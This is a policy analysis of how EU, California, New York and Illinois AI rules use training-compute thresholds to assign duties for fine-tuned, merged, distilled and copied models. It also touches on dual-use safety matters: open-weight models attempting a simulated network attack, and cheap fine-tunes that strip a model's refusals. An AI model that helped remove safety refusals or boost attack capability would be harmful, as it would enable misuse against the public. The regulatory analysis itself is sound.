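Training thresholds would still select the right models if extra inference produced dangerous results only from models already above them. Some of the evidence suggests that it does. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually gained more from large inference budgets, mostly because they could solve harder problems and solve them more reliably. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off first. AISI and Irregular also saw smaller gains from older models, which tended to lose track of their progress or fail to recover from mistakes.

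Open-weight models also remain behind on the hardest tasks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, reached step 17 on average in a 32-step simulated network attack, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. But even one success in ten may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, since ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success if they were independent.

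None of this evidence isolates the effect of training compute, because newer models also have better data and better reasoning training. R1 is the clearest exception, since it did so well with so little compute. A direct test would give the same reasoning training to models with known training compute above and below 10^25 FLOP, then run them on dangerous tasks with budgets from thousands to billions of tokens.

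Cost is a less dependable barrier than the size of the base model. Epoch AI finds that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, partly because models have improved. At that rate, a task that costs $10,000 in inference today would cost about $60 in two years.

For models above the threshold, the open question is how many tokens per task the developer should allow when testing. Meta could evaluate its 405B model at 50 million tokens per task and find nothing alarming. A hosting company could later run the same weights with a billion tokens, as researchers have done with a recent model on a software-rebuilding test. Under the EU's rules, Meta would still have to assess the risk at that higher budget.

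## July 2025: The European Commission's one-third rule for modified models

A company that trains someone else's model further can become the provider of the result under the EU AI Act, with its own duties to document and test it. The Act doesn't specify how much training this takes, but in July 2025 the European Commission suggested a threshold of one-third of the compute used to train the original model. For the 405B example, that means training on about 5.2 trillion more tokens, so hardly anyone who fine-tunes the model will come near it. The rule is easy to apply, but a model can change a great deal with far less training than that. The rule also leaves some models above 10^25 FLOP without anyone who is clearly required to report them.

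### The gap in the Act

Recital 97 of the AI Act states that general-purpose AI models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models". Recital 109 adds that the duties of anyone who modifies a model this way should be limited to the modification. But the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act does not settle who is responsible for a modified model or what kind of modification creates a new one.

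The definition of a provider covers anyone who "develops" a general-purpose model and places it on the market, but it leaves unclear whether modifying an existing model counts as developing one. If an afternoon of fine-tuning counts, every small company that sells a customised version of the 405B model is a provider. But if only training from scratch counts, a company could start from Meta's weights, use more compute than Meta did, and have no duties under the model rules.

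### The fixed amounts in the April 2025 draft

The Commission's AI Office first proposed two fixed amounts of compute. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, open for comments from 22 April to 22 May 2025, would have presumed that a modifier was a provider in these cases:

- Anyone who used more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP to modify a general-purpose model would have had the ordinary duties. This is a third of 10^22 FLOP, the amount at which the draft presumed a model to be general-purpose.
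- Anyone who used more than about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to modify a model with systemic risk would also have had the duties for such models. This is a third of 10^25.
- If the original model had no systemic risk, the modifier would have had the systemic-risk duties once the original compute and the modification together exceeded 10^25 FLOP. This applied only if the modifier knew the original figure or could reasonably be expected to know it.

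For the 405B example, the ordinary duties would have started at about 1.4 billion tokens of fine-tuning and the systemic-risk duties at about 1.4 trillion. The billion-token fine-tune from earlier sections would have been just under the threshold for the ordinary duties, so a company with slightly more data would have had to meet them.

The final guidelines replaced the fixed amounts with a fraction and no longer add the two totals together. They also raised the compute at which a model counts as general-purpose from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the two versions, notes that a developer's own later training could produce a new model under the draft but never does under the final text. The compute test for new models therefore now applies only to other companies.

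### The final test and its one-third criterion

Paragraphs 60 to 71 of the final guidelines cover downstream modifiers, meaning anyone other than the original provider who alters a model. The European Commission considers them providers only if they make a "significant change" to how general the model is, what it can do or how much systemic risk it poses. It took the idea from the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules, under which a product can count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type.

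Since a significant change is hard to measure, the Commission offers an "indicative criterion". A modifier counts as a provider if:

compute used for the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original model

When the modifier trains all the weights on more text, the number of parameters is the same in both compute figures and cancels out. The modifier therefore exceeds the threshold once it has trained on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer used.

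Training on the same trillion extra tokens takes 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP for the 405B example and 4.2 × 10^23 for the 70-billion-parameter model from earlier sections. As a share of each model's original training compute, the figures are almost equal, at 6.4% and 6.7%. This is roughly why the Commission prefers a fraction to a fixed amount. It wanted to treat models equally whatever their size, and to avoid discouraging people from modifying small ones.

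The Commission gives three reasons for placing duties on modifiers who cross the one-third threshold. Regulators and companies that build on the model may need to know how it has changed. The modifier has probably used a lot of new data, which raises copyright questions. And if the original model had systemic risk, its provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change that risk. The last reason implies that, below the threshold, the original provider's continuing risk assessment should account for the changes other people are likely to make to the model.

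Which compute counts depends on whether the original model has systemic risk. If it does, the modifier counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate private training data. For any other general-purpose model, the modifier counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. Suppose a company generates a trillion tokens with the 70-billion-parameter model and then trains the model on the best tenth of them. Generating the text takes 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP and training on it takes 4.2 × 10^22. Only the training compute would count. If the model had systemic risk, both would count, and the total would be more than four times as large.

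### Adding 5.2 trillion tokens to the 405B example

Meta trained its 405B model on 15.6 trillion tokens, so a modifier reaches the line at 5.2 trillion:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (5.2 × 10^12) ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

This would cost about $9 million at the prices Heim and Koessler used. Ten thousand A100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed would take almost four months. The compute required is 5,200 times that of the billion-token fine-tune, and about 36 times the amount Erben and colleagues guess Meta used for its own supervised fine-tuning of the model.

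A modifier close to the one-third threshold could struggle to tell which side it was on, since the Commission accepts compute estimates with an error of up to 30%. If Meta's reported total had an error that large, a third of the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.9 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. In practice this uncertainty affects very few companies, because the threshold is more than the entire training compute of many models.

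### When the modifier doesn't know the original compute

Developers often keep their training compute secret. If the modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the legal threshold for the original model's class:

- a third of 10^25 FLOP, or 3.3 × 10^24, if the original model has systemic risk;
- a third of 10^23 FLOP, or 3.3 × 10^22, if it doesn't.

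These figures in effect assume that the developer used only just enough compute to put the model in its class, but it may have used far more. If a model was trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a modifier who knows this can use up to 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP before becoming a provider, which is 50 times the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP allowed to one who doesn't. A company that modifies this model with 10^25 FLOP therefore has no model duties if it knows the original compute, but has all the duties for a model with systemic risk if it doesn't.

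The modifier can't count on the original developer to disclose the model's training compute. According to the European Commission, the technical file that providers keep for regulators includes the computational resources used. The Commission's summary of what providers must give to companies that build on the model mentions training data, technical specifications and intended tasks, but not compute. A company that licenses the weights of a very large model would do well to ask for the training compute figure in the contract.

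Anyone can count the parameters of a model with published weights, so the missing number is usually how many tokens the developer trained it on. In the 70-billion-parameter example, someone who knows the developer used 15 trillion tokens can train the model on up to 5 trillion more without exceeding the limit. Someone who doesn't know the number and can't estimate it can add only about 80 billion.

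The guidelines don't cover a modifier who has partial information. Suppose a company knows that the original model took at least 10^26 FLOP but not how much more. It can be certain that a modification of 10^25 FLOP is below a third of the original's compute, yet it can't estimate that compute to within 30%. Applying the fallback would be absurd, and the Commission would presumably accept the minimum figure, but the text provides only for an estimate or the fallback.

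Not knowing the original model's training compute can occasionally help the modifier, because the fallback threshold may be higher than a third of the true figure. If the Commission designated a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP as having systemic risk, a third of its training compute would be 2 × 10^24 FLOP, while the fallback would be 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

### A model above the threshold that nobody has to report

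Now suppose that company A trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Company B downloads it, trains it with another 2 × 10^24 and offers the result in the EU. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but B's share is only 22% of the original, well under a third. Whether either company must notify the Commission depends on how several parts of the guidelines fit together:

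1. The annex includes the training compute of reused weights in a new model's cumulative total. The modified model is therefore above 10^25 FLOP, and under the Act the Commission presumes that it has high-impact capabilities.
2. The duty to notify falls on the model's provider. B isn't one under the one-third criterion.
3. A is the provider of the original model, which is still below the threshold. Further training counts as part of A's model only if A or someone acting for A does it, and B acted for itself.

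So on the ordinary reading, nobody has to notify the Commission. If A had done the same training itself and produced identical weights, it would have had two weeks to notify the Commission and would then have had to meet all the systemic-risk duties.

This gap exists only when the original model took between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP to train, because adding a third to anything smaller doesn't bring the total above 10^25. In the 70-billion-parameter example, the modifier would have to add 59% of the original compute to cross the threshold, and would already have become a provider at one third.

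The April draft would have covered company B by adding the two totals together. The AI Office explained that otherwise nobody would have assessed the model's systemic risks, since the original had been exempt. The Commission doesn't explain in the final guidelines why it removed this condition. It may have wanted to avoid burdening companies that made small changes to a model just below the threshold. Under the draft, a company that used 1% more compute to modify a model trained with 9.95 × 10^24 FLOP would have acquired every duty.

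The Commission could still argue against B that moving a model into the systemic-risk class is a significant change in systemic risk, which is the underlying test. A court could also decide that B "develops" the modified model in the ordinary sense, regardless of the guidelines. But B would have good reason to be surprised, since it had followed the Commission's published criterion.

The table compares how the draft and final rules apply to the modifications discussed so far, assuming the modifier offers the modified model commercially in the EU and knows the original model's training compute.

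| Original model | Modification | Share of original compute | Modifier's duties under the April draft | Modifier's duties under the final criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405B example | 1 billion tokens | 0.006% | None | None |
| 405B example | 10 billion tokens | 0.06% | Ordinary | None |
| 405B example | 2 trillion tokens | 13% | Ordinary and systemic-risk | None |
| 405B example | 5.5 trillion tokens | 35% | Ordinary and systemic-risk | Ordinary and systemic-risk |
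| 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 2 × 10^24 FLOP | 22% | Ordinary and systemic-risk | None |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 2% | Ordinary and systemic-risk | None |

### Several modifiers in a row, and merged models

The guidelines don't address what happens when several companies modify a model one after another. Suppose three companies train the 405B example in turn, each using 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about 30% of what Meta used. Together they add about 90% to Meta's compute, bringing the total to about 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but none of them is a provider. Meta is responsible for the model it released and may not know that the later versions exist.

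A fourth company would also be unsure whether the "original model" is Meta's or the version it received. If it adds 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, that is 40% of the compute used to train Meta's model but only 21% of the total behind the version it received, so it would be a provider only on the first reading. That reading is stricter for companies late in the chain, but it gives every company the same threshold, whereas the second raises the threshold each time someone trains the model.

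It is also unclear whether a company must add up its own modifications. A company that trained the 405B example with 30% of the original compute in March and another 30% in September could claim to have made two modifications, each below the one-third threshold. The company should surely have to add them, since the Commission treats all of an original developer's training as part of a single model, but the text doesn't apply this approach to modifiers.

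The rule is also unclear for merged models. A company can combine two models of the same design by averaging their weights, which takes almost no computation. If each model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the merged model's total under the annex is 1.2 × 10^25, above the threshold for systemic risk. Whether the company that merged them is a provider depends on whether the second model's training counts as compute "used for the modification". The modification's compute is 100% of the original model's if that training counts and close to zero if it doesn't.

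### Fine-tuning through an API

So far, the modifier has had its own copy of the weights. Many developers of closed models instead let customers fine-tune through an API. The customer uploads examples, and the developer trains the model on its own computers, keeps the resulting weights, and lets only that customer use them.

It isn't obvious whether the developer or the customer has modified the model. In a footnote, the Commission leaves this to a case-by-case assessment and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. On that basis, the developer would usually be the modifier, and the customised version would be part of the developer's existing model. The customer wouldn't become a provider of the model, however much compute the customisation took.

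The customer is arguably the provider instead, because the Act also treats someone who has a model developed as a provider. The customer chooses the data and the purpose, and pays for the training. As with any commissioned model, the European Commission would look at who has authority over the training. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* similarly says the Commission's position depends on the level of modification and on operational control.

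Few customers will use close to a third of a large model's training compute through an API, so the question of who counts as the modifier matters more for the developer. If the developer is the modifier, its own risk assessment has to cover thousands of customised versions. That seems reasonable, since the developer can screen the training data, test the new weights and withdraw access. Meta can do none of these things for people who download the 405B model.

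### What a modifier who crosses the line must do

If the modified model has no systemic risk, the modifier's duties cover only its own contribution. A company that trains the 70-billion-parameter example with another 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 40% of the original compute, has to:

- document the modification for regulators and for companies that build on the model;
- have a copyright policy for the data it added;
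- publish a summary of that data;
- appoint a representative in the EU if the company is based elsewhere.

The modifier doesn't have to reconstruct the original developer's training records, which it has probably never seen. If it releases the new model under a qualifying open-source licence, it doesn't have to provide the documentation or appoint a representative either, but it still has the two duties concerning data.

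Compliance takes much more work when the original model has systemic risk. The Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, and the modifier must meet the same requirements as the provider of any other model with systemic risk and notify the Commission within two weeks. A company that trained the 405B example on 5.5 trillion more tokens would report 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP for the modification and explain how it calculated that figure.

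Recital 109 could suggest that these duties, too, are limited to the modification. The April draft rejected that reading and required a fresh assessment of the whole modified model, using any available information about the original. The final guidelines omit that explanation and state only that the modifier must comply. A fresh assessment still makes more sense, because nobody can test the added training separately from the weights it changed. Like the original provider's duties, this work continues as long as the modified model is available or in use. The modifier can probably try to rebut the presumption, as an original provider can.

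### Whether a third is the right line

The Commission expects the rule to affect few companies at present. It calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking" and expects more modifiers to qualify as providers as they use more compute. Cursor may already qualify, because its own training of Composer 2 apparently took about three times as much compute as Moonshot AI used to train the base model, or nine times the one-third threshold. If Cursor offers Composer 2 in the EU, it would be hard to argue that Cursor isn't the provider.

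The high threshold also protects small firms. In its questions and answers, the Commission writes that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances" and that the vast majority of developers can build on existing models without excessive burden. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* quotes a Commission spokesperson on the many European businesses that don't develop their own models. Requiring each of these businesses to test for a significant change in capabilities would be expensive, and most would find only a slight improvement at tasks such as answering questions about their products.

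The rule is weak because compute is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training of DeepSeek's R1-Zero took a fifth of the base model's pre-training compute. That training raised the model's score on a mathematics competition several times over, to 71%. If another company had done the same training on DeepSeek's base model, it would have been well below the one-third threshold. Yet such a large gain on difficult mathematics clearly seems to be a significant change in capabilities.

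The rule can also be too strict. Using a third more compute for ordinary pre-training lowers a model's prediction error by about 1.4% on Kaplan and colleagues' curve, and by about 4% on the Chinchilla curve as Pistillo and Villalobos used it. A company could exceed the threshold with a model that most users couldn't distinguish from the original. Pistillo and Villalobos's figure for a noticeable improvement was 14.4% of the original compute, less than half the Commission's fraction, though their calculation also concerned general training rather than reasoning. Neither the draft nor the final guidelines cite an experiment or calculation that yields the one-third figure.

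Changing a model's risk can take even less compute, since a brief fine-tune can weaken its refusals. The Commission can reasonably answer that this is a well-known thing to do to published models, so the original provider can foresee it and should account for it before release. This defence is weaker for new abilities that someone creates with 10% or 20% of the original compute, because the original provider can't know what data or methods they will use.

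A relative threshold also lets companies use the most compute on modifications when the original model is largest. A company could use 10^26 FLOP to modify the model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and have no duties under the model rules, because that is 20% of the original training compute. Another company that trained a much weaker model from scratch with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would have all of those duties. The April draft's fixed threshold of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would have avoided this.

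Some lawyers do not treat the one-third fraction as a complete test. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) says that whether a change is significant depends on the case, though exceeding a third generally creates a presumption that it is. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* gives an example of modest fine-tuning that stays well below a third and also doesn't materially alter the model. The artificialintelligenceact.eu guide *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* likewise advises a proper assessment of the modification. A company that stays at 20% but advertises a large gain in hacking ability would be unwise to rely on the fraction alone.

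### Legal force and the question of a 2026 revision

The guidelines don't bind companies or courts, and the one-third criterion only indicates how the Commission will apply its own test. The criterion still matters because the Commission alone enforces the model rules and has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. CADE reports that the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those fail.

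The Commission has promised to update the guidelines as technology changes. A note by the law firm Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News* (2026), published on 30 July 2026, could suggest that it has already done so, because the note dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026 in one place and to 28 April 2026 in another. Both dates are probably mistakes. The European Commission's official publication page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), still gave the date as 18 July 2025 on 1 May 2026, and Mayer Brown describes the same 10^23 FLOP criterion for general-purpose models as the 2025 text.

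In late April 2026, the Commission's FAQ repeated the one-third rule and both fallback amounts unchanged. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, followed on 27 July. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) calls the later dates for high-risk AI systems the package's most significant change. Those dates are separate from the rules on models.

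## 2024 to 2026: Copies and derivatives in US state laws and South Korea's AI act

The EU decides who is responsible for a modified model by the size of the modification. In 2024 California's legislature instead passed a bill that would have made the original developer partly responsible for other people's copies, including exact ones, but the governor vetoed it. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted milder laws with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A company that copies, serves or lightly fine-tunes someone else's model almost certainly has no duties under these laws. South Korea's act uses the same threshold, but its broader wording might cover a company that only serves someone else's model.

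### The models and copies SB 1047 covered

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote Senate Bill 1047, and the legislature passed it in August 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to two kinds of "covered model":

- a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost of more than $100 million;
- a model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

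Developers would have calculated the cost of training from average cloud prices when training began. At the prices Heim and Koessler used, 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million, so a model would have reached the bill's $100 million threshold at about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The 2 × 10^26 example would have cost $140 million and been covered. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute figures, but the dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation. If computing prices had halved, a developer could have used almost 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP before reaching $100 million.

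Anyone who did either kind of training was a "developer". For the one-trillion-parameter version of the 2×10^26 example, the fine-tuning threshold was 5 trillion tokens, or 15% of the original compute, compared with a third under the EU's criterion. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, explains that a company counted only its own fine-tuning toward this threshold, not any fine-tuning it might not know about that someone else had done before releasing the weights. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.

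The bill called lesser variations "covered model derivatives". These included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, and copies altered by means other than fine-tuning, such as giving them new tools.

The final wording of that last item describes fine-tuning with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. Taken literally, this means a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. A billion-token fine-tune of the 2×10^26 example costs about $4,200, so the result might not have been a derivative, although an exact copy was. The June 2024 version, summarised in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), had no cost condition in this item. Calvin presents the $10 million figure only as a way to exempt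 small fine-tuners from a developer's duties, so the exclusion of cheaper fine-tunes was probably a drafting mistake.

### What the developer owed for other people's copies

Some of the developer's duties applied only to copies it controlled. It had to protect these copies against theft and unsafe modification, be able to shut them all down promptly, and report safety incidents affecting them to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. Even if nobody had been hurt, the developer had to report any theft or accidental release of the weights that demonstrably increased the risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

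Other duties covered all derivatives, including those the developer did not control. Before training, the developer had to write a safety protocol with a procedure for testing whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The protocol had to explain how the tests accounted for later modifications and the possibility that someone could use the model to create another covered model. Before release, the developer had to take reasonable care to add safeguards that would prevent the model and its derivatives from causing such harm. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

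These duties would have continued after release. The developer would have had to review its precautions every year, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and keep its test records for as long as the model was publicly available plus five years. A developer that posted its weights online might have had to keep those records indefinitely, because it could not withdraw the copies. The annual compliance statement would have been due for as long as the model, or any derivative the developer controlled, remained in use or available.

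A hosting company that served an unmodified copy of the 2×10^26 example would have had none of these duties, because it would not have been a developer. But the bill had separate rules for anyone who operated a computing cluster with a peak of 10^20 operations per second, the same size as in Order 14110. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator would have had to identify the customer and assess whether it intended to train one.

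The operator also had to be able to shut down any resources the customer used to "train or operate" models. The rule could therefore have affected a customer that only served a model, if it used enough computing to qualify, but the bill gave no period over which to measure that computing. A company serving the 2×10^26 example to a hundred million people uses 10^26 FLOP in about 500 days, so on a broad reading its cloud provider would eventually have had to check its identity and be able to shut down its resources.

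### The dispute over open-weight models

Open-weight developers objected first to the shutdown duty. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that support open development, argued in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that an early version of the bill required developers to be able to stop copies of their models that third parties had downloaded. It pointed out that developers have no control over those copies.

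Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, replied that he had never intended this and had amended the bill to make it "crystal clear" that the duty did not apply once a model had left the developer's possession. The Assembly committee likewise wrote that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch". The final definition of a shutdown covers only models and derivatives "controlled by" the developer, so the sponsors had a complete answer to this objection, at least after the amendment.

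The duty to consider derivatives was a more serious problem for open-weight developers. In a letter to Wiener on 8 August 2024, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) objected especially to having to identify tests that would give "reasonable assurance" about derivatives. They wrote that the maker of a word processor can't provide assurance that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* said that Meta trains its Llama models to refuse dangerous requests but probably can't stop anyone from fine-tuning the refusals away. It suggested that the only way to comply might be to withhold the weights.

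The sponsors made several concessions a week after the letter. The amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a familiar standard in American negligence law. They also limited the developer's responsibility to harms it had caused or "materially enabled". Calvin gives the example of a criminal who turns a safe model into a dangerous one. If the criminal could have made the dangerous model just as easily from scratch, the original developer would not be responsible.

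Transformer's *Wiener* reports the senator's earlier assurance that developers would not be liable if someone else had significantly fine-tuned their model. Under the final bill, fine-tuning that used more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million produced a new covered model with its own developer. But someone could have spent about $20 million fine-tuning the 2 × 10^26 example without exceeding the compute threshold. The original developer would still have had to take reasonable care over the kinds of derivatives such fine-tuning might produce.

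So the bill could have prevented the release of some open-weight models, though it did not ban them all. Suppose tests showed that the 2×10^26 example could help a novice make a biological weapon, and that its refusals were the only protection. If anyone could remove those refusals with a $4,200 fine-tune, the developer would have had trouble arguing that publishing the weights posed no unreasonable risk. It could still have offered the model through an API, where it could keep the safeguards in place. According to Understanding AI, some of the bill's supporters thought it should work this way.

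### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, for reasons that had little to do with copies. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill would have applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether someone had deployed the model in a high-risk setting or given it sensitive data.

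His first objection applies to any compute threshold, and models such as DeepSeek-R1 have since made it stronger. His second would support giving more duties to the companies that run models, since they decide how to use them. Yet the law he signed a year later uses the same 10^26 figure and places no duties on those companies.

### How SB 53 counts compute

That law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Newsom approved on 29 September 2025, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). It mainly requires developers to publish information about their models and how they manage catastrophic risks. It doesn't include SB 1047's shutdown duty or category of derivatives.

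SB 53 covers foundation models, which are broadly trained models that people can adapt to many tasks. A foundation model becomes a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10^26 operations, and the definition has no dollar threshold. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

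The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines a "frontier developer" as someone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, "at least as much computing power" as the definition of a frontier model requires. If a frontier developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has additional duties.

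### A second firm fine-tunes the 2×10^26 example

Suppose a second firm obtains the 2×10^26 example and fine-tunes it with 10^23 FLOP. For the one-trillion-parameter version, this means training on about 17 billion tokens, at a cost of about $70,000. The definitions apply as follows:

1. The new version took 2.001 × 10^26 FLOP in total, so it is a frontier model.
2. By fine-tuning it, the second firm has arguably "trained" a frontier model.
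3. The firm itself has used only 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the amount required, so it is not a frontier developer.

The original run therefore counts toward the model's total but, on the natural reading, not toward the firm's. The firm's condition could be read differently because it refers back to the definition of a frontier model, which includes the original run. But if inherited compute counted, everyone who fine-tuned a frontier model would automatically meet the condition, and it would serve no purpose. The state's instructions for reviewing the law also support the narrower reading. Under them, the definition should apply to developers "who are themselves at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which doesn't describe a firm with a $70,000 training job.

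To become a frontier developer, the second firm would have to train this version of the model on about 17 trillion tokens, compared with 5 trillion under SB 1047.

In this case, a bank with $20 billion in revenue would have no more duties than a start-up, because a company has to be a frontier developer before it can be a large frontier developer. Revenue would matter if a court adopted the broader reading. The start-up would then have to publish a basic report when it released the model, and report critical safety incidents. The bank would also have to publish a full risk-management framework and summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk. Only the bank could face a civil penalty, of up to $1 million per violation, because Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* limits these penalties to large frontier developers.

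The narrower reading leaves a gap, because a frontier model can have no frontier developer. Suppose another company trains Meta's 405B model further with 7 × 10^25 FLOP, almost twice Meta's own compute. The total is 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP, so the result is a frontier model, but neither company is a frontier developer because neither has used 10^26 FLOP itself. In California, two companies can each use up to 10^26 FLOP and produce a model of almost 2 × 10^26 for which nobody has any duties. The EU would clearly treat the second company as a provider. Its one-third rule has a similar gap, but only for original models just below the threshold.

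California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* (Public.Law) requires the Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year afterward, whether to update these definitions. The department could propose adding together the compute of successive developers, but its recommendations don't change the law by themselves.

### New York's first version and its distillation clause

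The original version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act went further. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

As first signed, the act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety* reports that the act also covered models distilled from these if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, so a company that distilled a covered model could have come under the act while using less than a tenth of 10^26 FLOP.

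The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has no distillation clause. A student model now has to exceed 10^26 FLOP on its own to be covered. It is unclear whether the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs counts, because the act counts compute from the original run and later modifications but doesn't mention training data. The teacher's own training almost certainly doesn't count, since distillation produces a different set of weights rather than modifying the teacher's.

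That exclusion could matter more than the rule on fine-tuning, because a company can cheaply reproduce a model's abilities through distillation. The original clause would have covered the larger distillation projects, though a regulator would have had to prove which teacher model the company had used.

The amendment also replaced the compute-based definition of a large developer with one based on revenue, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. The revenue threshold is $500 million, as in California. The compute-based definition of an ordinary frontier developer also matches California's, so the second firm's 10^23 FLOP fine-tune would have the same result in New York.

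### New versions, stolen weights and hosting companies

Both laws require a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report must list facts such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and state to what extent outside evaluators were involved.

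Neither law gives a compute figure for a substantial modification. In New York, a large developer's framework must explain how the developer decides when a modified model needs a new report. The developer in the 2×10^26 example could set a test based on capability, and report a new version after a short run of reasoning training that greatly improved the model's hacking ability. It could also choose a test that few updates would meet. The regulator can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, but this power is of limited use against a company whose framework is lax.

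Publishing the weights counts as deployment in New York, because the term includes making a model available for others to modify or copy. The original developer has to publish a report when it releases the weights, but not each time someone downloads or alters them. Large developers must also review their frameworks at least once a year and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

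New York requires developers to report unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", and California's definition of such an incident has the same condition. If a hostile government copied the weights of the 2×10^26 example and hadn't yet hurt anyone, the developer would not have to report the theft under these provisions. This seems a serious weakness, because the authorities can do most about a theft before the thief uses the model. Large developers do have to describe how they protect unreleased weights, so a developer that ignored those precautions and had its weights stolen as a result could still have violated the law.

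After a reportable incident, a developer has 72 hours to report it in New York and 15 days in California. If the developer finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours, but only if the event meets the definition of a critical safety incident.

Hosting companies have none of these duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) concludes that companies that only use, deploy, license, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers. That fits the definition, because none of those activities involves training a model with 10^26 FLOP.

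In New York, only large frontier developers have to file a disclosure statement with the state and renew it at least every two years. The penalty clause is worded more broadly. It applies to "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" in New York without a required statement, at $1,000 a day. The act doesn't define a large frontier model, and "operates" could describe hosting one. But a hosting company that isn't a large frontier developer doesn't have to file a statement, so the penalty doesn't apply to it.

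### Illinois adds an annual audit

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, largely follows the other two laws. According to American Legal Blogger (2026), the act applies to those who train a frontier model with more than 10^26 operations, and some provisions cover only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The second firm in the example would again fall well short.

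Illinois also requires a new report for a substantially modified model, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) states that developers must report critical safety incidents to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency within 72 hours. Because the act closely resembles New York's, a theft of weights that has hurt nobody is probably not reportable in Illinois either.

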